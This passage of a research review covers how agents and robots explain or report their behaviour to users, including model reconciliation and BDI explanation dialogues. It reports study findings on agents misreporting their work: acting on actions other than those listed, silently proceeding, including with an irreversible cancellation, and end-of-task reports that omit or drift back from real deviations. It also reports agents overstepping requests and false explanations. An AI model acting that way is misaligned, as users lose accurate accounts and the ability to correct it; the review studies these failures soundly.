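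In one example, a five-step task has success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and each check, inspection or repeated step takes one unit of time. After a successful check at step 1, the best schedule is to check again after steps 2, 3 and 5. The agent can run the last two steps without a check between them because it is fairly reliable at that point and little work remains for an error to spoil.

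Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise simulated agents that went shopping, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the calculated checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people preferred them. The checkpoints saved about 29 per cent of the time when the mistake came early and only 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. Six of each person's seven trials contained a mistake, whereas about a third of tasks would have none at the success rates the researchers assumed. The checkpoints would therefore probably save less time in ordinary use, and even less with more reliable agents.

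A check is sometimes most useful when users don't expect one. People in the study considered shopping trivial and wanted few checks, but the agent often failed at it. In an earlier round with real agents, the most common mistake was listing one action and performing another. In one case, the agent listed July 4 as the start date of a trip, while the screen showed July 9. No method based on the agent's own account of its actions would predict surprise here, because that account contains nothing unusual.

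### Explaining always, on request or never

In *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared different policies directly. Sixty people each worked with a robot searching a collapsed building in the video game Minecraft. A researcher secretly controlled the robot. The participant watched the robot's video feed and marked victims, blockages and new openings on a map. Sometimes the robot left its agreed route because debris blocked the way or a hole in a wall offered a shortcut.

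For one group of 15, the robot always explained these changes without being asked. For a second group it explained them only on request, and for a third it never explained them. Most people in the pilot runs made no requests, so the researchers added a fourth group, which also got explanations only on request but practised asking the robot questions beforehand. The practice led to more questions about where the robot was and what it had found, but not to more why-questions.

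The policy made no significant difference to how many victims people marked correctly (*p* = 0.73), how accurate their maps were (*p* = 0.14), how hard they found the work or how much they trusted the robot. In pairwise comparisons, people who always got explanations drew more accurate maps than those who had practised asking (*p* = 0.02), but their maps were not significantly more accurate than those of people who got no explanations. With six possible pairs, that one difference would no longer be significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

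Wang and colleagues overstate this experiment's findings when they cite it as evidence that well-timed explanations improve team performance. Chiou and colleagues did find, in a separate regression, that teams with a moderate number of explanations did better than those with few or many. But the number of explanations wasn't assigned to teams, and the count included only answers to why-questions, not explanations the robot volunteered. Explanations may also have been of little use in this experiment, because the robot made no mistakes and participants could often see the debris on the video feed.

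### When should coding and web agents report something unexpected?

A coding agent may run dozens of commands in one task, so its user can't follow every step. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026) asked 203 developers why they step in and when they want the agent to check with them. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 per cent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 per cent). Only 34 per cent mentioned risky commands. Of the developers who stepped in over unrequested changes, 59 per cent wanted the agent to check with them when it departed from its plan, compared with 34 per cent of the other developers.

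These answers suggest that a departure from the agreed plan is a good trigger for coding agents, much as Gervasio and colleagues proposed for drones. But a check-in only helps if someone reads it. In the same survey, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. *Rasoi* (2026), which tested a tool for visualising an agent's changes to code, found that developers didn't want to watch the tool continuously and used it mainly after large changes or failed attempts at debugging.

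An agent can also learn from the moments when users take over. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people doing 400 web tasks with an agent and trained language models to predict, before each of the agent's actions, whether the user was about to intervene. Users intervened at only about one step in eight, so a model that never predicted an intervention would still be right nearly 90 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore also scored the timing of each prediction, with larger penalties for false alarms that came long before the real intervention. In a user study, agents that used these predictions got usefulness ratings 36.8 per cent higher than agents without them.

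However, users don't always intervene because they are surprised. Some of Guo and colleagues' participants took over because the agent couldn't handle a drop-down menu. Others didn't mention which brand of toothpaste they wanted until they saw the agent choosing one. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, includes a clearer mismatch. A user asked for a change to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands, so the user interrupted and repeated the request word for word. The agent can tell from the repetition that it has done something unexpected, but not whether the user would like to know why.

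People also differ in how much they want to hear from an agent. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests whether personal agents remember if their user prefers only the result, a sentence before and after the task, or a sentence for every step. In a study of imagined scenarios with 30 participants, Oh, Do and colleagues (*Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 2026) found that trust fell sharply after an agent once took more or less initiative than participants wanted, even when the result was correct. Returning to the preferred behavior did not always restore trust.

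Several tests suggest that agents report much less than their users need. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) gave agents tools that returned only part of the relevant evidence. When the action was reversible, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. When the action was an irreversible cancellation, one model often mentioned that another item had matched the request, but only after cancelling.

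*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) gave three open-weight models instructions that conflicted with the user's remembered preferences. In 887 runs the model settled the conflict by calling a tool, and in 98.8 per cent of these it wrote no text to the user. The researchers attribute this to the response format, in which the tool call is the whole output. If they are right, even an agent that predicted surprise perfectly would need a separate channel to tell the user.

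An agent's report at the end of a task doesn't reliably tell the user where the agent departed from its plan. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of their work and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven. The further an agent had departed from its stated plan, the more its report drifted back towards that plan. A user who relies on the report is therefore most likely to miss large departures.

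## What should the agent say when it knows what the user believes?

Even if an agent knows what the user believes, the two may disagree about dozens of things, most of which may have nothing to do with the agent's plan. Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced in 2017 in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, chooses what to explain by looking for a small set of corrections that would make the agent's plan the best one in the user's model too.

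Suppose a robot is delivering a parcel to an office in another part of a building. It can choose from four routes, whose travel times are measured in minutes.

| Route | Cost | What the user believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 3 | It is open | It is blocked |
| Stairs | 4 | The robot can climb them | The robot can't climb |
| Garden | 4 | It is dry, but the door to it is locked | The door is open, but the garden is flooded |
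| Lift | 5 | It works | It works |

The user expects the robot to take the corridor and is puzzled to see it waiting for the lift. The robot could correct the user's beliefs about the corridor, the stairs, the garden door and the flood, but it doesn't need to correct all four.

### When does a plan make sense to the user?

In this method, a model is a complete planning problem. It contains the initial facts, the goal and the available actions, each with preconditions, effects and a cost. The cost of a plan in a model is the total cost of its actions if the plan reaches the goal in that model, and infinite otherwise. A plan is optimal in a model if no other plan has a lower cost there.

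Let A be the agent's model, U the user's model and π the agent's plan. C(π, M) is the cost of π in model M, measured here in minutes, and C\*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M. Taking the lift is optimal in the robot's model, because C(lift, A) and C\*(A) are both 5. In the user's model, C(lift, U) is also 5, but C\*(U) is 3 because the user thinks the corridor is open, so the lift seems to take two minutes longer than necessary.

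An explanation E is a set of corrections to U. Each one adds a single item that is in A but not in U, or removes a single item that is in U but not in A. The item can be a fact, a goal, or a precondition, effect or cost of an action. In the 2017 paper, a set of corrections counts as an explanation if it makes the plan look closer to optimal than before. A *complete* explanation makes the plan fully optimal in the corrected model:

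C(π, U + E) = C\*(U + E)

If the robot says only that the corridor is blocked, the user will think the stairs are the best route, one minute faster than the lift, and will probably ask about them next. If the robot adds that it can't climb, the lift is the only route left in the user's model, so the explanation is complete. No single fact is enough, because either the corridor or the stairs would still look better than the lift, so the smallest complete explanation includes both facts.

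Simpler methods of choosing facts do worse on this example. If the robot listed all four differences, it would mention a garden route that the user had already ruled out. If it listed only the differences that concern actions in its plan, it would say nothing, because the plan uses only the lift, and it and the user agree about the lift.

The robot can say even less if the user asks about a particular alternative, or foil. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a version in which the explanation only has to show that the plan is at least as good as the alternatives the user raised. If the user asks "Why not the corridor?", the robot only needs to say that the corridor is blocked. A user who was also thinking of the stairs can then ask about them.

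Every correction has to agree with the agent's own model, so the agent never says anything it believes to be false. Without this rule, a search for short explanations would favour lies. For example, the robot could claim that the lift takes two minutes, which would be enough to make the lift the best route in the user's model. The user could correct this error by timing the ride, but not by learning any of the four true facts. The 2017 paper raised the possibility of such deception, and a 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues describes later work that drops the rule and produces false explanations.

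### Explanations that a later fact can undo

After hearing the two-fact explanation, the user still believes that the garden is dry and the door to it is locked. Suppose they find the door open an hour later. They would now think the robot could have crossed a dry garden in four minutes, so the five-minute lift would look like a mistake again, even though both the robot's explanation and what the user learned afterwards were true.

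A *monotonic* explanation avoids this problem. It is complete, and it stays complete no matter which other true facts the user learns later. The equation above must therefore hold for E and for every larger set of true corrections that contains E.

| Facts the user has learned | Best route in the user's model | Is the lift optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Corridor, 3 | No |
| Corridor blocked | Stairs, 4 | No |
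| Corridor blocked, robot can't climb | Lift, 5 | Yes |
| The same, plus door open | Garden, 4 | No |
| Corridor blocked, robot can't climb, garden flooded | Lift, 5 | Yes |
| All four | Lift, 5 | Yes |

The smallest monotonic explanation has three facts, because the robot must also mention the flood. It can still leave out the door, since a flooded garden is no use whether the door is open or not.

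This guarantee covers only what is true when the robot speaks. If someone clears the corridor that afternoon, even an explanation listing all four facts will be out of date. The user could also hear a false rumour that the garden has dried out.

An explanation that stays valid as the user learns more sometimes needs different facts from the shortest complete explanation, not just additional ones. The 2017 paper gives the example of Fetch, a real robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Tucking the arm lowers the body automatically. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm before setting off. The shortest complete explanation is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. But if the user later learns that the body must be lowered too, they will think the plan is missing a step to lower it. The smallest monotonic explanation replaces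 the original fact with two others: the body must be low before the robot moves, and tucking the arm lowers it.

The value of the extra information depends on how long the user will deal with the agent. A visitor who sees the robot once will probably never try the garden door. Someone who works in the building may well hear that the door is open, perhaps from the robot itself. If the robot mentions the open door when it explains another delivery next week, it will undermine its earlier explanation of the lift.

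### Searching through the differences

To find the smallest complete explanation, the program first checks whether the plan is optimal in the user's model. If it isn't, the program tests the models one correction away, then those two corrections away, and so on until it finds one in which the plan is optimal. For the lift, it tests the user's model, four models with one correction and up to six with two, which is at most 11 of the 16 possible models.

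The program can skip most of these. A new correction can help only if it concerns an action in the agent's plan or in the plan that currently looks best to the user. At first, taking the corridor looks best to the user, so the program tests the correction about the corridor. The stairs then look best, so it tests the correction about climbing. It finds the answer at the third model.

To find a monotonic explanation, the program instead starts from the agent's model, as though the user knew everything, and looks for facts it can safely leave out. It can leave out the open door. Leaving out any of the other three facts makes a different route look better, so the program needn't test any larger omission that includes one of them, and it tests only five models in the lift example.

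The search is slow because each test requires solving a planning problem. With *n* differences, there are 2ⁿ possible models, so ten differences give 1,024. The 2017 paper reports search times for four problems in BlocksWorld, a standard benchmark in which a planner stacks blocks. The search took between 2 and 19 seconds with three differences, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours with ten.

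How much the agent can leave out of its explanation depends on the task. The researchers created faulty user models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. In BlocksWorld, the smallest complete explanations included two or three of ten possible corrections, and the monotonic ones included three to five. In a planetary rover task, both kinds included only one or two of ten. But in a package delivery task, both included four or five of five, so the agent had to reveal almost everything. Real misunderstandings are rarely random, so these figures are a poor guide to how long explanations would be in practice.

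The researchers also tried a faster approximation that doesn't check whether the plan is optimal. It stops when the plan works in the corrected model, every action in it is useful, and either the corrections have made the plan more efficient or the user's original plan no longer works. In the lift example, this search would stop after the blocked corridor and leave out the stairs. In the experiments, it usually produced explanations of the same length as the exact method. On two of the package problems, it was almost three times as fast but gave only three corrections when a complete explanation needed five.

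Even an exact search may not settle what to say, because two explanations can be equally short. If rubble blocks the corridor in two places, the robot could mention either. The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues cites a study in which people valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory. Facts are easy to count, but their number doesn't measure how interesting, believable or easy to understand they are.

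### Can people use these explanations?

In 2018 some of the same researchers tested the method on people, in a paper also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* but subtitled "An Empirical Study". In the study, a robot inside a damaged building knew which passages were open, while a human commander outside had a map from before the disaster.

In the first experiment, students played the robot. They saw the true map, a planned route and the commander's outdated map, and marked corrections on the outdated map to convince the commander that the route was the best. Each student explained 12 plans. Twelve students had no limit on what they could mark, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were the smallest complete ones.

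People produce explanations like the algorithm's mainly when someone asks them to be brief. The maps had few differences and there was no time limit, so listing them all took little effort. More students agreed that the corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some added things the algorithm leaves out, such as a comparison of the plan's cost with a particular alternative's.

In the second experiment, 27 people played the commander. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's route and had to decide whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map, or skip to the next map. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for an explanation. The researchers also warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible plan, although none of the plans was impossible.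 Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $10 based on their score.

People who asked for an explanation usually gave the right answer. Most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand, and most also strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown during the study. But whenever the robot gave a smallest complete explanation or listed every difference, the researchers counted "optimal" as the right answer, so a participant could have scored perfectly on these explanations by always clicking "optimal" without reading them. The study also had no group that judged the plans without access to explanations. The study shows that people accept corrections to a map as an explanation, but it is weaker evidence that they worked out from the corrections why the route was best.

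Sometimes the robot took the route that looked best on the commander's map. Participants asked for explanations of these routes less often than of other routes, but still did so about a third of the time. The scoring may partly explain this. A correct answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one, and an explanation used up 5 points, so asking for one improved the expected score if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The researchers also suggest that people can't always tell which route is shortest, even on their own map.

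The size of that difference is uncertain because the comparison included only 40 cases in which the route matched the commander's expectations. The paper also reports 447 cases in total, but 27 people judging 12 maps each would give only 324.

### Doing what the user expects instead

An agent can also avoid the need to explain by behaving as its user expects. Researchers call a plan *explicable* if it is close to one that the user would expect. This can mean that the two plans have similar sequences of actions, or that the agent's plan is nearly optimal in the user's model. The plan must also work in reality. The delivery robot has no fully explicable plan because the user expects it to take the corridor or perhaps the stairs, and it can't use either.

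An explicable plan may still be hard to predict. If two routes look equally short, either would make sense to the user, who can't tell in advance which one the robot will take. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore treat predictability as a separate property. They also distinguish *legible* behavior, which helps the user work out what the agent is trying to do.

*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) describes a planner that can combine the two approaches. In one example, the commander of another robot in a damaged building expects it to take a passage that is now blocked. The robot could do the extra work of clearing rubble from a different passage and go that way, and it would have to explain only that the expected passage is blocked. It could also take an easier route through gaps left by collapsed walls, but then it would have to explain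 two new openings as well as the blockage.

The planner chooses the plan π and explanation E that minimise this total:

|E| + α × (C(π, A) − C\*(A))

Here |E| is the number of corrections, and the bracketed term is how much more the plan costs than the agent's best plan. After the corrections, the plan must be optimal in the user's model. The designer sets α, which determines how many corrections the agent would make to save one unit of cost. If α is zero, the agent chooses the plan that needs the fewest corrections, however much it costs. If α is high enough, the agent chooses its own best plan and explains it with as few corrections as possible.

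The 2018 study reports the average cost and length of explanation for three kinds of plan. The last three columns show the total for different values of α, with the lowest in bold.

| Plan | Corrections | Cost | α = 0.1 | α = 0.3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | **2.5** |
| A compromise | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | **1.9** | 4 |
| The plan the user expects | 0 | 16 | **1.05** | 3.15 | 10.5 |

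Doing what the user expected took the robot almost three times as much effort as its best plan. That is worthwhile only if communication is very difficult, as it might be for a Mars rover with a weak radio link. The averages behind this comparison come from different sets of maps, so they only illustrate the trade-off.

The formula also treats each plan as a one-off, which makes explaining look worse than it is. An explanation can correct the user's model permanently, but a robot that goes along with a mistake is penalized every time. At α = 0.1, the expected plan has the lowest total for a single trip. Over three trips its total rises to 3.15, while the total for explaining the robot's best plan once stays at 2.5 if the user remembers the explanation.

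Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the formula considers only the robot's side, leaving out the effort a person spends following an explanation or working out whether a plan makes sense. They suggest learning a separate α for each user because, in their experiment, some people asked about nearly every unexpected plan while others rarely asked. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a more flexible formula that allows a plan to remain somewhat puzzling but penalizes it for this. This suits cases where clearing up the remaining confusion would take a long explanation or a large detour.

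They also show how a planner can treat explaining as an action, like moving or opening a door. The planner can then decide when to explain as part of the plan, and account for what the user will learn just by watching. If the user sees the robot open a door, for example, the robot doesn't have to tell them it was unlocked. According to the 2020 survey, planning this way is computationally no harder than ordinary planning, whereas the earlier search through whole models was often too slow to be practical.

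*Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes explanations and expected behavior as two ways to keep the robot's model and the user's expectations as similar as possible. This is a more ambitious aim than making one plan look optimal. After the two-fact explanation of the lift, the user accepts the plan but is still wrong about half of the original differences. The explanation is enough for a single delivery, but the user's next prediction about the garden will probably be wrong.

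### When the disagreement is not about cost

The original method explains why a plan is the best one available, but people also disagree about whether a plan will work. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) uses a logic of knowledge to describe such cases. A discrepancy exists if, after a sequence of actions, one side would know that something is true and the other wouldn't. For instance, if the user thought the lift was broken, the robot would know that taking the lift leads to the office, but the user would not. The paper uses this idea to connect research on answering contrastive questions with research on correcting what the user knows.

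If the lift broke down as well, the robot would have no plan to defend and would have to explain why it can't deliver the parcel at all. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, adapts model reconciliation to this problem. Hybrid systems combine distinct modes with continuous change, such as a pump that is either on or off while the water level gradually rises. The method examines possible paths through the modes and uses linear programming to look for an *irreducible infeasible set*, a group of constraints that can't all be met but could be if any one were removed. For example, a tank may have to be full within ten minutes, hold 100 litres and have a pump that delivers only 5 litres a minute. Relaxing any of the three could solve the problem, so a user who doesn't see why the task is impossible needs to know all of them. Sarwar tested the method on models of an automated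 warehouse and a water-level monitor.

Other researchers have used language models to avoid writing out the user's beliefs in advance. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for a wheelchair with a robotic arm. The system starts from a user's question, such as "Why can you not grasp the greenish cup?" This reveals part of what the user believes, namely that there is a cup and that the robot should be able to grasp it.

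The language model then compares the question with the robot's records in four steps. It checks whether the records include that type of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has detected the object in the room, and whether an unmet precondition is blocking the action. If the robot has detected the object but the action is neither available nor blocked, the system infers that nobody has taught the robot to do it. The robot reports the first answer that accounts for the problem. If the user objects, for instance by saying that the microwave is open, the robot can correct its records.

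This is quicker than searching every combination of corrections, but the explanation may be incomplete. Suppose the user asks why the robot can't pour from a thermos into a mug. If the robot hasn't detected the mug, it will say so and stop, even if it also hasn't picked up the thermos. The user will discover the second obstacle only after dealing with the first.

Besch and colleagues tested the system in simulation, running each example three times. The explanations were always correct on the 13 examples in which the robot had failed to detect an object, and 79 per cent were correct on the 11 examples with an unmet precondition. Many of the errors came from obscure names in the robot's records. For example, a kitchen cabinet was listed under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for an Ikea bag. When the researchers added a dictionary of such names,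 accuracy rose to 92 per cent. They chose this remedy after looking at the failures and tested it on the same 11 examples, so accuracy on new ones may be lower. A language model that was given the same images but not the robot's records did considerably worse on every task. The tests show that the system can usually identify the right fact. They did not involve users, so they don't show whether hearing that fact clears up the user's confusion.

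## How can questions and answers find the point of disagreement?

In model reconciliation, the agent needs a model of the user before it can choose what to say. In 2021, Dennis and Oren proposed a dialogue for BDI agents that can start without one. The agent and the user each have their own account of what the agent did and why. They start from an action that one of them did not expect, or missed, and ask each other for reasons until they reach a plan, a priority or a perception on which their accounts differ. The extended 2022 version adds a strategy for choosing questions and a proof that a reply is always possible.

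### A robot program made of four plans

Dennis and Oren use a deliberately small programming language called SimpleBDI. Each plan has a priority, a condition (the beliefs that must hold), a list of beliefs to add or delete, and at most one action. Goals are written as beliefs, such as "I have the goal of reaching the site". The main example is a rover, perhaps on Mars, that has to drive to a site via a waypoint and drill for a sample.

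| Condition | Belief changes | Action | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has received an order to take a sample | Delete the order, add the goal of reaching the site | None | 4 |
| It has that goal, is at the start, and the terrain is safe | It is now at the waypoint, not the start | Drive to the waypoint | 4 |
| It has that goal, is at the waypoint, and the terrain is safe | It is now at the site, with the goal of taking a sample | Drive to the site | 2 |
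| It is at the site and has the goal of taking a sample | Delete the goal | Drill | 1 |

The program repeats a cycle of three stages, each lasting one time step. First, the rover perceives, adding or deleting beliefs based on its sensor readings and messages. It then selects the highest-priority plan whose condition holds, choosing at random if there is a tie. Finally, it executes that plan by changing its beliefs and carrying out the action. If no condition holds, it does nothing in that cycle. A rover that gets its orders at time 0 and runs into no problems completes the four plans in four cycles and drills at time 11.

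A belief in this program can come from perception or from a plan. The rover believes that the terrain is safe because it perceived this, but it believes that it is at the waypoint because the plan for driving there added that belief, whether or not the wheels turned. An explanation may therefore have to go back through several earlier plans before it reaches something the rover perceived.

### Three records for each participant

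Each participant keeps three records of the run. The first is their own trace, which for the robot is what its program actually did and for the user is what they think the robot perceived, selected and did. The second is a partial picture of the other participant's trace, which for the robot is its user model. The third is what the other participant has denied, such as that the robot selected a certain plan.

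The denials need a separate record because not mentioning something is different from denying it. If the user hasn't mentioned the terrain, the robot can't conclude that the user thinks it is dangerous. But if the user says the terrain was not safe at time 10, and the robot's trace shows that it was, they have found a disagreement.

At the start, each participant has only their own trace, and their other two records are empty. When the robot says that it selected a plan at time 16, the user adds this to their model of the robot's trace. Questions add nothing to either side's records. The rules allow participants to assert only what their own traces contain. Dennis and Oren prove that if a participant's model of the other is accurate before a move, it is still accurate afterwards. So if the user follows the rules, the robot's model of the user can be incomplete but not wrong.

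### From an action back to its causes

A dialogue begins when one participant asks why an action did or did not happen at a particular time. The rules then determine which replies are possible.

| Move | Possible replies |
|---|---|
| Ask why an action did not happen | Say that it did, or ask why the other thinks it happened |
| Ask why an action happened | Say that it did not, or name the plan that caused it |
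| Name the plan selected at some time | Accept it, ask why, name a different plan, or say that the plan is unfamiliar |
| Name a different plan for the same time | As above, or say that one's own plan has at least equal priority |
| Ask why a plan was selected | Give every belief in its condition, and say how long each has held |
| Assert a belief | Accept it, ask why, or say that it did not hold for some of that time |
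| Deny a belief | Ask why it did not hold |
| Ask why a belief did or did not hold | Name the perception or earlier plan that added or deleted it |

A move stays open until the other participant makes a suitable reply, and the dialogue ends when no move is open. Neither side may repeat a move. The order of turns is not fixed, so a robot explaining a plan can list all its conditions at once or discuss them one at a time. Dennis and Oren show that the same disagreements can be found either way, and leave the question of which suits people better to later experiments.

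In the kitchen robot example, different mismatches lead to different endings. Suppose the user asks why the robot drove to the dishwasher, and it names its plan for opening the door. If the user has never heard of this plan, they can say so, and the dialogue ends by revealing a missing rule. If they know the plan but expected the robot to fetch the cups, they can name the plan for fetching them instead, which may reveal a difference in priorities. If they ask why the robot selected its plan, it will answer that the cups need storing and the door is shut. A user who thought the door was open can then ask why the robot believes it is shut, and the robot will reply that it perceived a shut door.

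A dialogue can trace an explanation back only as far as a perception, because perceptions come from outside the program and the program cannot explain them. The robot will give the same final answer whether or not its sensor is faulty, so the user may still have to look at the door.

"Accept" has a narrower meaning in these rules than in ordinary conversation. Participants can accept a plan or a belief only if it is already in their own trace, so accepting one means that their account agrees, not that they have been persuaded. The rules also include a move for accepting a denial, but Dennis and Oren note that nobody should ever be able to use it. Participants deny a belief only after the other side has asserted it, and the other side can assert only beliefs in its own trace.

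### Asking only about what one did not expect

These rules allow pointless questions. A user who expected the rover to drive to the waypoint could still ask why it did, and then question every belief behind the plan. Dennis and Oren's program generated many dialogues with digressions that would look redundant to people. Their strategy for disagreements cuts these digressions by letting participants ask "why" only about things that conflict with their own trace.

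| Question | What the questioner's own trace must show |
|---|---|
| Why did this action happen? | The action did not happen at that time |
| Why did this action not happen? | The action did happen at that time |
| Why was this plan selected? | A different plan, or none |
| Why did this belief hold? | The belief did not hold |
| Why did this belief not hold? | The belief held |

The formal system represents a mismatch through its conditions for asking "why". A user may ask why the robot drove to the dishwasher only if that action is missing from the user's own trace. (One sentence in the 2022 paper reverses the conditions for actions, but the paper's list of conditions and its proof use the version given here.) Participants following the strategy also ask "why" whenever these conditions allow it, and choose at random if several such questions are possible.

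The condition excludes some users who need an explanation. For example, a user may correctly expect the robot to drive to the dishwasher, but only because they wrongly think it will unload clean cups. Their trace contains the right action, so they can't ask about it, and their mistake stays hidden until it leads them to expect a different action.

A trace also cannot represent a user having no idea what the robot will do, because each time step contains either an action or no action. Gilbert's baffled user, who expected nothing in particular, can therefore use the dialogue only by acting as if they had expected the robot to stand still.

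### Why did the rover stop?

In Dennis and Oren's first example, the rover reaches the waypoint and then perceives that the terrain ahead is no longer safe. The human participant doesn't know this, so the rover's trace and the human's trace separate.

| Time | Stage | Robot's trace | Human's trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Execute | Drives to the waypoint | Drives to the waypoint |
| 15 | Perceive | Terrain no longer safe | Nothing new |
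| 16 | Select | No plan applies | Plan for driving to the site |
| 17 | Execute | Does nothing | Drives to the site |

The human asks why the rover did not drive to the site at time 17. The robot finds no such action in its trace, so it asks why the human thinks it should have happened. The human names the plan for driving to the site, and the robot asks why that plan would have been selected. The human then gives the three beliefs in the plan's condition: the rover had been at the waypoint since time 14, had held the goal of reaching the site since time 11, and had been on safe terrain since time 6.

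The robot agrees about the waypoint and the goal, but objects that the terrain stopped being safe at time 15. When the human asks why, the robot answers that it perceived this at time 15. The 12-move exchange starts with an action that didn't happen and ends with the one perception on which the two traces differ.

Under the basic rules, instead of raising its objection about the terrain, the robot could have asked why the human believed that the terrain was safe at time 6. The human would have answered, correctly, that the rover perceived this at time 6. Both traces share that perception, so the answer would have closed the question, and the human would still not know why the rover stopped. The strategy forbids the robot from asking this because the robot also believed that the terrain was safe at time 6. The robot can only point out when this changed.

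The example also shows that the rules require a lot of the user, who has to identify the right plan, state its three conditions and give the time at which each became true. Few people could do this for a robot they hadn't programmed. The robot had the answer from the beginning, but the rules don't allow it to reply "Because the terrain wasn't safe" when someone asks why it did not do something.

The robot asks first because an action may belong to several plans, and it doesn't know which one the user had in mind. But only one of the rover's plans involves driving to the site, so it could safely have guessed. It could have said that this plan needs safe terrain, and let the user object if they had meant a different plan.

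A later paper, Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), takes this more direct approach. It describes how an agent can answer "Why X instead of F?" in a single reply by leaving out reasons that don't help to explain the choice between the two. In one example, an agent going to fetch coffee has six reasons for getting out its own staff card, but gives only two when asked why it didn't get a colleague's. However, the method explains actions that the agent carried out, and the rover at time 17 did nothing.

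### Walls before barrels

The other example concerns priorities. A robot makes a daily inspection of a site such as a nuclear waste store. One plan tells it to inspect the walls if they are on the schedule, and another tells it to inspect the barrels if they are. Today both are due. The human believes that walls come first, but in the 2022 version the robot's program gives the two plans equal priority. (In the 2021 version, it ranks barrels above walls.)

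The human asks why the robot did not inspect the wall at time 14, and the robot asks why it should have. The human says that the robot selected the wall plan at time 13. The robot replies that it selected the barrel plan instead. The human says that the wall plan has priority, and the dialogue ends after five moves.

The robot now knows what they disagree about, but the human does not. The human has learned that the robot chose the barrels, and may suspect that it ranks them higher or thinks the walls aren't due today. Dennis and Oren claim only that at least one participant will be able to identify the disagreement. They note that telling the other participant would be easy, but they leave that step out of the dialogue. A user who wanted to know why the robot skipped the wall still hasn't been told that it ranks the two jobs equally and happened to pick the barrels.

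Following the strategy exactly would work less well on this example. When the human names the wall plan, the robot is allowed to ask why because its own trace contains a different plan, and under the strategy it must ask whenever it can. The human would answer that it is time for the daily inspection and that the walls are on the schedule. The robot agrees with both statements, so it would accept them. No move would then be available, and the dialogue would end without either side mentioning the barrels. The robot would know that the human expected a different plan, but not why. To find a difference in priorities, somebody has to name a competing plan, and a participant who always asks "why" first may never do so.

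Ties between plans cause another problem, because a participant can say that a plan has priority when they rank it equal to or above the other, but the listener records it as strictly higher. Suppose the human also knew that walls and barrels rank equally, and had imagined the robot picking the walls. The human could end the dialogue with the same words as before, and the robot would record a disagreement about priorities that does not exist. This could not happen in the 2021 version, where no two plans had the same rank.

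### What the proofs establish

Dennis and Oren prove that a participant always has a legal reply to an open move. The proof goes through the moves one by one, and it works because each assertion comes from a run of the program, where every step has a source. If an action took place, some plan included it. If the program selected a plan, the beliefs in its condition held. If a belief held, a perception or an earlier plan had added it. They also prove that the strategy always allows a reply, even though it forbids some questions.

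Every dialogue also ends, because each reply either closes the matter or leads within a few moves to an earlier time, and nothing happened before time 0. For example, an action at time 17 leads to a plan selected at time 16 and then to a perception at time 15. Participants can't argue "it was", "it wasn't", "it was" indefinitely, because the rules don't allow them to answer a denial by repeating the assertion.

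The upper limit on a dialogue's length grows exponentially as a programmer adds plans. Dennis and Oren calculate that the number of moves grows at most in proportion to gᵀᵏ (*g* to the power *T* × *k*), where *g* is the number of beliefs in a plan's condition, *T* is the number of time points and *k* is the number of plans. They describe this as polynomial in the size of the plan library and of the conditions, but *k* is in the exponent. The rover has four plans with up to three beliefs in each condition, and the times from 0 to 17 make 18 time points, so the formula gives 3⁷², or about 2 × 10³⁴ moves.

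The rule against repeating a move gives a far lower limit. With four plans, seven beliefs, three actions and 18 time points, each participant has fewer than 6,000 different moves available. This count does grow polynomially with the size of the program and the length of the run, so the conclusion is right even though it doesn't follow from the formula. Neither limit is much help in estimating the length of a typical conversation, such as the one about the rover, which took 12 moves.

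The most important result is that if the two traces contain different actions at the same time, there is a dialogue that ends with an unfamiliar plan, a claim about priority or a perception. The proof relies on both participants running the program from the same starting point and, by assumption, without errors. If they had the same plans, priorities and perceptions, they would select the same plans and reach the same actions, apart from random choices between equal options. A difference in actions must therefore come from a difference in one of these.

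Dennis and Oren prove that a suitable dialogue exists, but not that participants will find it, with or without the strategy. The dialogue with the question about the terrain at time 6 and the one that leaves out the barrels are both legal, but they stop too soon. To give users a guarantee, a designer would need a strategy that always finds the cause, and would have to make sure that the user hears it.

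### Two programs talking

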